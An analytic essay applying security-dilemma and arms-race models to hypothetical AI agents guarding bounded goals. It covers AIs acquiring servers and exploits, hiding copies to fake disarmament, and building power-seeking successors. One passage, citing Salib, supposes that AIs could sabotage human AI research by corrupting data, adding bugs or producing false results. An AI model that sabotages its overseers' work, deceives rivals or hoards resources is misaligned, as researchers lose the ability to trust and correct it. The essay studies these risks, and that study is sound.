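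These results also leave out what happens after the fight. Mehlum and Moene (2005) show in *Fighting against the odds* that if winning today gives the winner an edge in later fights, the stakes rise, and fighting may intensify as the sides become more unequal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that a party that cares enough about the future may prefer war to a settlement that would be better in the short run, because winning changes the rivals' positions for a long time. This may apply to an agent instructed to preserve an archive forever, because its goal gives the distant future as much weight as the present.

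Robert Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) gives a more peaceful picture of repeated rivalry. It models two states that repeatedly divide their resources between arms and the things they want, and that can attack each other. Peace can last if each state has enough arms to make an attack unprofitable for the other, but both must keep spending resources on those arms every year.

### Two agents that each need 20 units

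In another illustrative case, each agent still starts with 100 units but has a bounded goal that needs 20, and neither values having more.

Suppose first that the contest only divides the common pool, and that each agent knows how little the other needs. If neither arms, each receives 100 units, five times what it can use, so neither has to arm. Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, notes that the agents in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than taking resources by force, and neither agent in this example would gain anything it wants by force.

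But the agents don't have a reason to stay unarmed either, since each could spend 80 units on fighting and still receive its 20. Under the ratio formula, an unarmed agent would also lose everything if its neighbor acquired a single unit of arms by mistake. Under the difference formula with *k* = 0.01, an unarmed agent would get about 27 units even if its neighbor put all 100 into fighting, so it could safely stay unarmed without knowing anything about the neighbor's aims.

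Next, suppose that a contest is certain and that the loser loses everything, including its archive. Each agent has to keep 20 units in its archive. The other 80 are useful only for improving its chance of winning, so both agents spend all 80 on the contest, and each wins half the time.

| Fighting effort per agent | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agents, common pool | 33 | 50 | 80 |
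| Bounded goals, common pool, each knows the other's need | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded goals, certain contest, loser loses everything | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A greedy agent limits its arms because they use up resources it wants for other things. An agent with a bounded goal has no such reason to economize, but it also has no reason to take what it can't use, so it can be more peaceful than a greedy agent when only the surplus is at stake. When the archive itself is at stake, the lack of a reason to limit arms matters more, and the bounded agent arms more heavily than the greedy one at any *m* below 4.

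The figure of 80 depends on the surplus being worthless. If each spare unit is instead worth one hundredth as much to the agent as the archive, perhaps because the agent also values leaving servers for the town council to use, then at *m* = 1 each agent spends only 25 units on fighting. In general, each agent spends *m*/(4*v*) units, up to the number of spare units it has, where *v* is the value of a spare unit relative to the archive. At *m* = 1, the agent spends less than 80 only if a spare unit is worth more than 1/320 of the archive. A designer might be able to give spare units this small amount of value.

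The outcome also depends on the winner being unable to rebuild from what it captures. If an agent could put its own 20 units into fighting and restore the archive from whatever was left in the pool, two such agents could put 90 units each into fighting and leave just enough for one of them. This kind of recovery would be possible for an archive with a hidden backup but not for a statue.

The assumption that a contest is certain may be the most important. Suppose that fighting happens only if at least one agent arms, and that an armed agent always beats an unarmed one. An agent's chance of keeping its archive is then 1 if the other agent holds back, one half if both arm, and 0 if only the other arms. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's terms, greed is 0 and fear is one half. Holding back is never better than arming, so any doubt about whether the other agent will hold back is enough to make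 both arm.

If a lone attacker had a 5% chance of losing its own archive in the fighting, it would do slightly worse than if it had also held back. An agent would then do better to hold back, but only if it was more than 10/11 sure that the other would too. Under these assumptions, two agents with modest goals can therefore remain at peace, but only if attacking carries a penalty or they trust each other a great deal.

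### Guards that could become rivals

An agent with 80 units to spend on defense might want to build a system more capable than itself. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI might choose not to, because the new system could take its resources.

Gans's model starts from what economists call a jungle economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without using any resources to do so. An AI that makes paperclips begins with no strength but can use resources to gain it. Each increase in strength lets it take the resources of slightly stronger people. If those resources are always worth more than the ones it used to get stronger, the AI continues until it can take everything from everyone. Gans notes that an AI that wanted less than everything would leave some resources for humans, though he also cites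 Bostrom's worry that such an AI might endlessly check whether it had met its goal.

Gans then adds two assumptions. The AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialized goals, and only an AI that specializes in gathering power can gain it. If the paperclip AI switched on such a specialist, the specialist would be stronger than its maker and would want the same resources. The paperclip AI would then face the same control problem that humans face with the paperclip AI. It would expect to make no paperclips with the specialist switched on and could make some with it off, so it leaves the specialist off. It can still build research AIs, since they have no power to take anything from it. An AI that restrains itself this way can get resources only through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that humans are no worse off for its existence.

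One objection is that the AI could give the specialist a limited job, such as gathering enough power to supply the paperclip AI and then stopping. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished. It would keep accumulating power if it might need more later, and it wouldn't switch itself off while there was any chance its maker still needed it. So the archive agent would have the same trouble limiting its guard that the town council might have limiting the archive agent.

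This reply depends on the claim that a limited job is hard to specify. A guard with an end date, or one that accepted a 1% risk of failure, might stop. Gans also left open whether an AI could improve *itself* while keeping its original goals. If it could, it would not need a separate specialist, and his reason for expecting restraint would no longer apply. A human could still build a power-seeking AI on purpose. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans's own summary of the argument, describes this as the greater risk.

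Many defenses, such as backups and better locks, aren't agents and so can't turn against their owner. Gans's argument therefore gives the archive agent no reason to avoid them. If he is right, AIs should prefer passive defenses, which Jervis also thought safest, to capable guards.

Salib (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* without relying on Gans's assumptions, which he considers contestable. The usual argument that humans should fear advanced AI has three premises: an AI can be highly capable whatever its goals are, most goals make power and survival useful, and giving an AI the right goals is hard. Salib argues that all three also apply to an AI that is considering building a better one.

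Salib gives two reasons to doubt that an AI could solve the problem by copying its own goal into its successor. First, two AIs with the same goal are competitors if each gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. Second, the original AI may have learned to value something slightly different from what its training rewarded. Suppose training rewarded it for making paperclips, and it came to value bending metal. If its successor learns from the same rewards to value casting paperclips in molds, the successor will make more paperclips but be a disaster by the original AI's standards.

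Researchers have seen a mild version of this. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI learned to collect keys and open chests in a virtual world with more chests than keys. When the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys at least as much as the chests they opened.

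The point about competing copies seems weaker for a bounded goal. The goal "keep these files intact" is met no matter who keeps them, so a copy that protects the same files is an ally. A successor to the archive agent would be a threat mainly if the archive agent had instead learned to value something narrower, such as the files on its own disks, or if retraining changed what the successor valued.

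Salib then asks whether an AI would notice the danger in time. Most people can understand the risk from a more capable AI, few can improve AI, and nobody, he writes, has made sure that an improved AI has the right goals. He expects AIs to acquire these abilities in the same order. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

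But an agent may understand a risk and still take it. Many people who understand the risks of advanced AI are building it anyway, and Salib acknowledges that an arms race could push AIs to do the same. The certain contest above shows how. Without a guard, each archive has a 50% chance of surviving. Suppose that a guard would raise this to 90% if the other agent had none, but that there is a 20% chance that the guard turns on its maker. Building it still raises the archive's chance to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If both agents build guards and the guards cancel out, each archive has a 40% chance, which is worse than if neither had built one. An agent with no rival and a 99% chance of success would never take this 20% risk, so fear of its own guard restrains an agent least when it has a dangerous rival.

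If the guard is less trustworthy, with a 50% chance of betrayal, the game becomes a Stag Hunt like the one described earlier. Building a guard first lowers the archive's chance from 50% to 45%, so neither agent wants to start. But an agent whose rival already has a guard should still build one, since this raises its chance from 10% to 25%. Salib suggests in a footnote that AI development may also be a Stag Hunt. He thinks AIs might agree to hold back more easily than humans, partly because there may be only a few of them at first and partly because they might be able to show each other their code.

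Salib points out that humans could keep improving AI even if every existing AI refused to, so AIs that feared their successors would have a reason to stop the humans too. He suggests they might corrupt research data, add bugs to code, damage hardware, or produce false results that lead researchers into dead ends. Salib thinks this could even prevent humans from destroying themselves with superintelligent AI. But a laboratory that discovered the sabotage would probably see it as an attack, even if the AI's only goal was to protect its archive.

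## Two AIs unsure of each other's aims

Two AIs could misread each other just as that laboratory might misread the sabotage, because each can see what the other builds but not why. Suppose archive agents in two neighboring towns each want only to protect their own records. Neither would gain from attacking the other, but each might still arm, or even strike, because it expects the other to do so first.

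In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling examined whether two rational players who fully understood this predicament could still fall victim to it. A small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each player comes to fear the other's fear of attack. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* illustrates the problem with two gunslingers, each likely to die if the other shoots first. Each has to shoot as soon as she thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects her to.

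Arming is less drastic than shooting, so it leaves more room for peace. As an illustration, suppose each archive agent has these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent arms** | 8 | 5 |

As in the earlier Stag Hunt, restraint does better only if the rival is likely enough to hold back, and here that means a chance above 5/7, or about 71%. Greed is −2 and fear is 5, and the threshold is

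fear / (fear − greed).

The agent can lower this threshold by making betrayal less harmful. If a dormant backup raises its worst payoff from 0 to 4, fear falls from 5 to 1, and the agent needs to be only one-third sure of its rival.

Without the backup, an agent can arm even though it thinks its rival is probably harmless. Suppose agent A is 90% sure that agent B is a security seeker. A security-seeking B will hold back only if it trusts A, and A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it doesn't. The chance that B holds back is then 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%, which is too low for A to hold back, so A arms. If B can work this out, it should arm too.

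### How small doubts spread

In Schelling's formal model, false alarms might lead a player to attack by mistake. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that uncertainty about what the other player wants can have the same effect.

To see how, imagine that an agent is about to meet a random member of a population. Of all the agents it might meet, 10% always arm. Another 20% arm if they expect more than 5% of agents to arm, 30% arm if they expect more than 25%, and the remaining 40% arm if they expect more than half. (An agent with the payoffs in the table arms if it expects more than 29%, so it is most like the 30% group.)

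The 10% of agents that always arm frighten another 20% into arming, which brings the total to 30%. That frightens another 30%, and the new total of 60% is enough to frighten the rest. All the agents end up armed, although 90% of them would have held back if the others had.

If only 4% always arm, and the other 6% join the most trusting group, the aggressive agents alone no longer give anyone else a reason to arm. Everyone could still end up armed if everyone expected it.

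Baliga and Sjöström's own model has two players who each decide whether to build new weapons. A player who doesn't build loses *d* if the other does, and a player who builds alone gains a small amount *μ*. Building costs *c*, which differs between players, and each knows only its own cost. If the other player builds with probability *p*, it is worth building when

*c* ≤ *pd* + (1 − *p*)*μ*.

Suppose *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.1, and each player's cost of building is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only the 1.25% of players with costs below 0.1 would build against an opponent that was certain not to. But a 1.25% chance of meeting one of them is enough to make 2.8% of players build, which is enough to make 4.7% build, and so on. The share reaches 39% at the tenth step and 100% at the fifteenth. The players can reason through all fifteen steps before either has built anything, so there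 may be no visible build-up for anyone to interrupt.

Whether doubt spreads this far depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If *F*(*c*) is the share of players whose cost is *c* or less, the condition is that *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* at every cost. When it holds, there are always enough players with slightly lower costs to frighten the next ones into building, so everyone builds, however small *μ* is. If players with low costs are rare enough, the fear stops spreading before it reaches those with higher costs.

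The spread also fails if both sides know what one of them wants. Suppose everyone knows that B is peaceful. A then has no reason to fear B except that B might arm out of fear of A. The small chance that A always arms isn't enough to make B arm, so B holds back and A can too. Making one AI's aims known may therefore be enough to prevent the spread, even if the other's aims stay unknown.

Messages can help even when they don't directly change either player's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström found that if each player can call itself a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to build, there is a pattern of behavior that reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, as long as players who always build are rare enough.

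This works even though everyone wants the opponent to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Players with fairly low costs of building care most about matching the other's choice, and they can do so by saying "hawk", because two hawks both hold back, while a hawk and a dove both build. Ordinary players sincerely call themselves doves. Players with very low costs also call themselves doves, hoping to build against an unarmed opponent. Since the players with fairly low costs have called themselves hawks, there is a gap in the range of costs among the doves, which lets ordinary players trust one another.

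Baliga and Sjöström's example of a false dove is Hitler, who signed a 1935 agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's but didn't intend to keep it. Their result is still encouraging for AIs because it holds even when messages are easy to fake. But it requires greedy agents to be rare and both sides to understand the messages in the same way.

Using a later bargaining model, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) found that one side's toughness encourages the other to be tough when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a tough opponent gives a player more reason to back down.

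### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, developed a simpler model of arms races between the world wars. It leaves out beliefs and describes only how quickly each side adds weapons. If the two sides hold stocks *x* and *y*, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's stock, while *a* and *b* measure how strongly each side holds back because of the expense of its own stock. The terms *g* and *h* stand for grievances or other motives that don't depend on the rival's stock.

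The race settles down if *ab* is greater than *kl*. One extra unit of *y* eventually raises *x* by *k*/*a* units, and each of those raises *y* by *l*/*b*, so the extra unit leads to a further increase in *y* of *kl*/(*ab*) units. When *ab* is greater than *kl*, this is less than one, so each round of reactions is smaller than the last.

Suppose both sides start with nothing, *a* and *b* are 1, and *g* and *h* are 10. If *k* and *l* are 0.5, an extra unit on one side leads its rival to add half a unit, which leads the first side to add a quarter of a unit. Both stocks approach 20, twice what each side would hold if its rival had nothing. If *k* and *l* are 1.5, the rival's response to an extra unit leads the first side to add 2.25 units, and the stocks grow without limit.

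| Years | Each side's stock, *k* = *l* = 0.5 | Each side's stock, *k* = *l* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | 18 | 224 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,948 |

Even mild reactions can produce a runaway race if expense hardly restrains the agents. This may be true of archive agents, which have little else to do with their resources. If *a* and *b* fall from 1 to 0.4, the milder reactions in the first column produce a runaway race, because *ab* is then 0.16 and *kl* is 0.25. The earlier race between two guardians, in which each always wanted 4.6 units more than its rival, is exactly on the boundary, with *ab* equal to *kl*. In Richardson's equations, the guardians' stocks would grow forever but at a steady pace.

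In an unstable race, slightly smaller first purchases can lead both sides to disarm instead of racing. Suppose *k* and *l* are 1.5 again but the two sides feel goodwill toward each other, so *g* and *h* are −10. If each starts with 19 units, both will disarm completely within six years, but if each starts with 21, their stocks will grow without limit.

Multiplying every coefficient by 365 wouldn't change whether a race is stable, but ten years of the race would take only ten days. AIs that can buy servers and copy themselves within hours might leave humans very little time to notice whether their race is stable.

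Richardson described his equations as an account of what people would do if they didn't stop to think. The equations treat a rival's new stock the same way whether it is a fence or a bomber, and they include no attempt by either side to persuade the other that it is harmless.

### The case that security seekers seldom fight

The political scientist Andrew Kydd thought such persuasion should usually succeed. He argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that genuine security seekers can generally recognize one another and seldom fight.

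Two security seekers come into conflict only because they are uncertain of each other's aims, so they have good reason to reduce that uncertainty. Kydd thought they could do so because a greedy state gives up more than a security seeker does when it takes certain peaceful actions. He pointed to four sources of evidence about a state's aims: its ideology, its treatment of minorities at home, its treatment of weak neighbors, and its policies on weapons and arms control. Democracies also argue about their aims in public, which makes those aims easier to learn. If two states stay in an arms race despite these ways of learning each other's aims, the most likely explanation is that at least one of them is greedy.

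A costly signal is an action that reveals an agent's aims because an agent with other aims would lose too much by taking it. Reassurance is the use of such signals to convince others that one's aims are peaceful. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that reassurance works when trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He applied this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

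His central idea is to start with lower stakes. Suppose our two agents meet twice, and the payoffs in the first meeting are 0.7 times those in the second. A security seeker has the payoffs in the first table, while a greedy agent gets 10 from arming against a restrained rival and 8 from mutual restraint. Each agent thinks the other is 40% likely to be a security seeker, so in a single meeting both would arm.

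Now suppose security seekers hold back in the first meeting, and in the second only if both sides held back in the first. A security seeker earns 9.8 on average by holding back at the start and 9.3 by arming. A greedy agent earns 9.9 by arming immediately and 9.2 by pretending to be peaceful until the second meeting. Each kind of agent therefore does better by acting on its real aims, so after the first meeting two security seekers can trust each other completely.

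The stakes have to be right. If the first meeting matters too little, greedy agents will fake restraint, and if it matters too much, security seekers will be afraid to try it. With these payoffs, honest signaling works in the following ranges:

| Initial chance that the rival is a security seeker | Size of the first meeting relative to the second |
|---|---|
| 40% | 53% to 91% |
| 20% | 23% to 28% |
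| 5% | 5.2% to 5.4% |

Kydd is right that a suitable range exists at every level of trust in this example. But at 5% trust, the agents would have to know each other's payoffs almost exactly to find it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's two-meeting model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played repeatedly for small sums of money. The experimenters told players whether their own payoffs were peaceful or hostile, but gave them only the odds for their partner's. Peaceful players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth one-fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were between these two levels, as Kydd predicted.

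They also failed much more often than he predicted. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, 60–80% of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. At some of those stakes, the model predicted that every peaceful pair would cooperate. AIs might calculate better than undergraduates playing for a dollar, but each AI would also have to believe that the other calculated better.

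### Which signals an AI could send

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that it is harder for a state to convince a rival that its aims are peaceful than that it is willing to fight. A leader who publicly promises to resist an invasion, and means it, loses nothing by making the promise. But a state that cuts its army to reassure one neighbor is more exposed to all its other neighbors, even if it is sincere. Purely defensive weapons avoid this problem when they are cheap and easy to distinguish from offensive ones, but then many greedy states would buy them too.

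Yoder also notes that a greedy state whose power is growing has a strong reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to stop. Early in this century, American observers found China's cooperation hard to interpret for this reason. Good behavior by an AI whose abilities were growing quickly would be hard to interpret for the same reason. If it expected to dominate its neighbors in a month, even a very greedy AI would give up only a month's use of their servers by leaving them alone until then.

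This weakens two of Kydd's sources of evidence, the treatment of minorities and of weak neighbors. Ideology is probably even weaker evidence. A government that fakes a peaceful ideology has citizens who hear its speeches and may hold it to them. An AI could write any number of peaceful manifestos with almost no effort and invent a record of its copies debating them.

Disarmament might also be easier for an AI to fake. Observers can watch a navy cut up a battleship, but when an AI deletes a thousand copies of itself, they can't easily rule out another copy hidden somewhere else.

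Giving away physical resources seems more promising. Suppose an archive agent has 100 servers and needs 20. If it transferred some of the other 80 to the town council, it would lose only protection. A greedy agent that did the same would also lose servers it wanted for their own sake, even if it had more hidden elsewhere. Kydd's argument depends on this kind of difference in what the agents lose, and a bounded goal makes the difference larger. But an agent facing an armed rival may value protection above everything else, so it would make sense for each agent to give up a few servers at a time and watch whether the other does the same.

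An agent could also give its rival the power to destroy what the agent protects, as human rulers commonly did when they exchanged hostages. An achievement that is easy to copy is safer, but less useful as a hostage. The weather archive would work badly because its agent could keep a secret copy. An agent that guards a statue can't do that, so its offer would be more convincing.

A rival that could inspect the agent's program might learn its aims without the agent having to make any of these sacrifices. Until that is possible, an AI's most believable signals will probably be those that leave it less able to defend itself.

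### Why highly capable agents might still fight

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked when highly capable AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs with abilities as broad as a person's) would fail to avoid conflict on their own. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the part of that work on causes, Clifton calls a conflict costly if there was another outcome that everyone involved would have preferred. Building on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations for war, he attributes nearly all such conflicts between rational agents to private information, an inability to commit, or a failure to coordinate.

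Private information leads to conflict when an agent gambles on its rival's weakness. Suppose two greedy agents are dividing 100 servers, and one of them could safely ask for 50. It thinks that if it asks for 80, there is a 70% chance that the other will give in and a 30% chance of a fight that would leave it with 30. Asking for 80 would get it 65 servers on average, so it risks the fight. Two agents that each needed only 20 servers would have no reason to gamble.

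A bounded goal helps less with a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but can't trust each other to keep it. Suppose an archive agent has a 50% chance of defeating its neighbor today but only a 10% chance next year, because the neighbor is growing faster. Let *h* be the probability that the neighbor leaves the archive alone if the agent waits. The archive then survives with probability *h* + 0.1(1 − *h*), so waiting is better only if *h* is above 44%. If the agent had an 80% chance of winning today, *h* would have to be above 78%. Even if the neighbor sincerely intends to leave the archive alone, it has to convince the agent that it will still intend to next year.

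The same problem affects an otherwise attractive way to settle disputes over something indivisible. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two countries that let a trusted war simulator decide who gets a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. On average, a real war is worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker one, while a simulated war is worth 60 and 40 because neither has to fight. But Clifton notes that the loser of a random draw has no reason to accept the result unless it is bound to.

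Agents can also make binding commitments that conflict. Two archive agents might each commit to destroying any armed system within a certain distance of its own server, without knowing that the two zones overlap. These commitments would make a fight unavoidable, even though each agent made its own to protect a bounded goal.

Clifton suggests that highly capable AIs might get around some of these problems by letting rivals examine copies of them, or by building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. He gives three reasons why this might not be enough. Building a more transparent successor could take time that an agent can't spare while a rival is gaining on it. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect a rival or redesign themselves. And very complex agents might have to run simulations that take a lot of computing power to find out how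 willing another agent is to fight.

Making agents better able to commit could also make things worse before it makes them better. Clifton points out that agents may make more threats when their threats are more believable, and that incompatible commitments have more chances to arise when more agents can bind themselves. He suggests commitments with a fallback, so that agents whose demands clash would bargain again before doing anything else. The two archive agents could have agreed on such a fallback for their overlapping zones.

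Some agents might also want conflict or be too willing to accept it. Clifton considers an agent that would accept losses to harm another, and one that would rather punish its rival forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. He thinks agents that lose nothing from conflict are unlikely, but milder forms of these preferences would still leave fewer peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

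Training could produce such preferences by accident, particularly if it rewards AIs for doing better than their opponents. Suppose a developer trains several archive agents together and keeps whichever one loses the fewest files. An agent could improve its chances of being kept by protecting its own files or by damaging another agent's. The developer might end up with an agent that attacks other archives even when its own is safe.

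## Computing power as a stockpile for attack and defense

An archive agent that buys a thousand servers could use them to guard its own files or to break into its neighbor's. How much the purchase should worry the neighbor depends on the two variables at the center of Jervis's 1978 article. The offense–defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defense. Distinguishability is whether an observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis combined the two into four possible worlds:

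| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers can't tell them apart** | "Doubly dangerous": security seekers buy the same weapons as greedy states, arms races are likely, and a crisis tempts both sides to strike first | A milder dilemma: two security seekers of similar size can usually both be safe |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but attacks can still pay; security seekers get some warning | "Doubly stable": security seekers have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and greedy states give themselves away |

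Jervis thought most of history resembled the top right world, because fortifications favor the defender but the armies behind them can also advance. European leaders before 1914 acted as if they lived in the top left world, because they expected short wars that the attacker would win. Jervis argued that if they had understood their own weapons, they would have found themselves in the bottom right world. Two AIs could likewise mistakenly believe that each other's software gives the attacker the advantage.

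The balance between attack and defense helps determine how strongly each side reacts in a race like Richardson's. If it takes two units of defense to offset one unit of attack, and those units could also be used to attack, each response is twice as large as the last. If half a unit is enough, the race dies out. But if one side responds with something that can't be used to attack, such as a wall, the race ends there whatever the balance is.

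*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* complicates this ranking with a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they then need a lot of arms to deter attacks and any wars are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. But a quick war is little better for an archive agent, which still loses everything it cares about.

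### Sorting an AI's holdings

Jervis calls a weapon purely defensive if it keeps others out but cannot enter their territory. Fixed forts do this, and so did Russia's choice of a different railway gauge. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. The table applies both variables to six things an AI might accumulate. The entries are rough judgments, and a particular agent's situation could change any of them.

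| Holding | Which side it helps | What an observer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened storage | Defense, since a copy costs much less to make than to find and destroy | Usually that it is defensive |
| Sensors | Defense near home, attack when they reach into a rival's network | Their range, if the observer can find them |
| Energy reserves | Whichever side the machines they power are on | Whether there is far more than the archive needs |
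| General computing power | Depends on how much each side has | Roughly how much there is, but not what it is doing |
| Cyber tools | Patches help defense, working break-in programs help attack | Very little, since software is easy to hide |
| Factories | Depends on what they make | What they make today |

Hardened storage is the closest computing equivalent to a fort. An underground vault full of disks poses little threat to a neighbor, although the backup copies inside might deter an attack because they would survive it. But greedy states build forts too. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to rethink their foreign policies once fortifications kept France out of Germany. Likewise, an AI has less to fear from attacking others if nobody can reach its own archive.

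Sensors are harder to judge. An alarm on the archive's own server threatens nobody, but a monitoring system that reaches into a neighbor's network could also map where the neighbor keeps its copies. Anti-aircraft missiles are similarly ambiguous. Egypt relied on them to cover the battlefield when it attacked Israel in 1973, even though they look defensive because they have to wait for the enemy's planes.

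For energy and factories, quantity is the best clue to whether an agent is preparing for attack or defense. In January 1939, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain argued that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, so it could not want more arms for defense. A neighbor might similarly wonder why an archive that fits on one server needs its own power station. This inference can be badly wrong about an agent that fears hypothetical enemies, because such an agent may not consider any quantity excessive.

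### Why computing power is the hard case

When an agent looks for flaws in software, it reads the code or feeds the program strange inputs until something breaks. It may then write an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to break in, to confirm that the flaw is real. Attackers and defenders both do this work, on the same kind of machine. Afterward, the defender writes a patch, while the attacker keeps the exploit. If two archive agents run the same operating system, an agent that searches its own system for flaws is also searching the other's. When an agent doesn't need to search, it can use the same machines to run its archive.

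A single AI system can already find, exploit and patch software flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that systems competing in the AI Cyber Challenge could do all three on their own in real open-source software. DARPA, the American defense research agency, ran the two-year challenge, which ended in August 2025. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need such offensive skills because tools that only look for flaws struggle to predict how attackers will exploit those flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that building AI for defense may also speed up offense.

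Jervis noted that France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, whereas Germany needed them to break through French lines whether or not France had any. This difference made tanks at least somewhat offensive. The same reasoning works less well for exploits, because a peaceful agent has reason to write them to check its own repairs, even if no neighbor writes any.

Computing power also removes most of the warning that Jervis relied on. A state that wants to attack usually has to build offensive weapons first, which takes time and is hard to hide. A server can switch from patching to attacking within seconds and without moving. Inspectors could count chips under a treaty, but they would learn only what the owner could do. The archive agent's neighbor therefore has to plan for an attack by all thousand servers at any time, even if they are currently only making repairs.

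A defender might switch from defense to attack without any greedy motive. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a hypothetical case in which two states deploy AI agents, one to attack networks and the other to protect them. The protecting agent might learn that active defense works better than passive defense. Both sides could then keep escalating their cyberattacks unless humans stepped in.

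One way out of the security dilemma may be to watch what an agent does with the flaws it finds. If the archive agent reports every flaw in the software it shares with its neighbor, both can repair them, and the agent's own exploits stop working. A greedy agent would lose more by doing this, so reporting is a costly signal of the kind Kydd described. The neighbor can also check the list against flaws it finds itself. Suppose the agent has found every flaw but is hiding a random fifth of them. If the neighbor finds ten flaws, there is only about an 11% chance that all ten will be on the list. But an agent that wanted to cheat would hide the flaws its neighbor was least likely to find, so the check would catch it less often.

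### A hundred software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the balance can also change when both sides invest more in what they already do, whereas Jervis wrote as if each technology favored one side. In their models of ground invasions and attacks on software, growing investment favors offense at first and defense later.

Their software model starts with *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*. Neither side's discoveries affect which flaws the other finds, nobody adds new flaws, and each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until there are none left. The expected number that the attacker knows about and the defender has missed is then

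*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability *x*. The number open to attack is 100*x*(1 − *x*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws open to attack | Extra finds the defender needs to offset one more by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | about 0.11 |
| 0.99 | about 1 | about 0.01 |

At *x* = 0.1, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has probably missed nine of them. If the attacker finds one more flaw, it can therefore nearly always use it, but if the defender repairs one more, there is only a 10% chance that the attacker knows about that flaw. At *x* = 0.9 the odds are reversed. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends. In the last column, that amount falls from nine dollars to one cent, even though the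 technology stays the same.

The invasion model works in a similar way. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, with room for one unit of troops at each, and attackers need more than twice the defenders' strength at a point to break through. If each side has two units, the defender can put only a fifth of a unit at every point, so the attacker masses its troops at two points and gets the equivalent of 1.2 units across. If each side has five, the defender can put half a unit at every point, and no attackers get through.

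Garfinkel and Dafoe list sufficient conditions for this pattern. A defender that fully covers a point must be able to hold it, and enough investment must let the defender cover every point. Lower investment must leave gaps, and getting through even one must do some damage. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor hits its target 70% of the time and the defender fires two at every missile. On average, 0.9 missiles out of 10 get through, and nine out of 100. An agent that guards a statue from missiles could be worse off at every step of a race, even if it always matched its rival.

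In the model, two archive agents that both keep buying computing power seem to be in the most danger midway through the race. If both go from *x* = 0.1 to *x* = 0.5, the number of open flaws on each side rises from 9 to 25, although both wanted only safety. A freeze at that point would keep both agents at the highest number of open flaws. They would do better to stop early or to continue until they had found nearly everything. But if each unit of effort finds about 63% of the remaining flaws, finding 99% of all flaws takes more than six times as much effort as finding half.

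Unlike the earlier race between two guardians, the race in this model also has a stopping point. Suppose the neighbor can find 10 of the 100 flaws in the agent's software, and the agent will tolerate the neighbor finding only one that is still open. The agent then has to find and repair 90. With the same effort, it could find 81 open flaws in a neighbor that had repaired only 10 of its own 100, so the neighbor has good reason to build up as well. Once the neighbor can also find 90, the agent needs to repair almost 99. Repairing 99 is enough even against a neighbor that can find every flaw.

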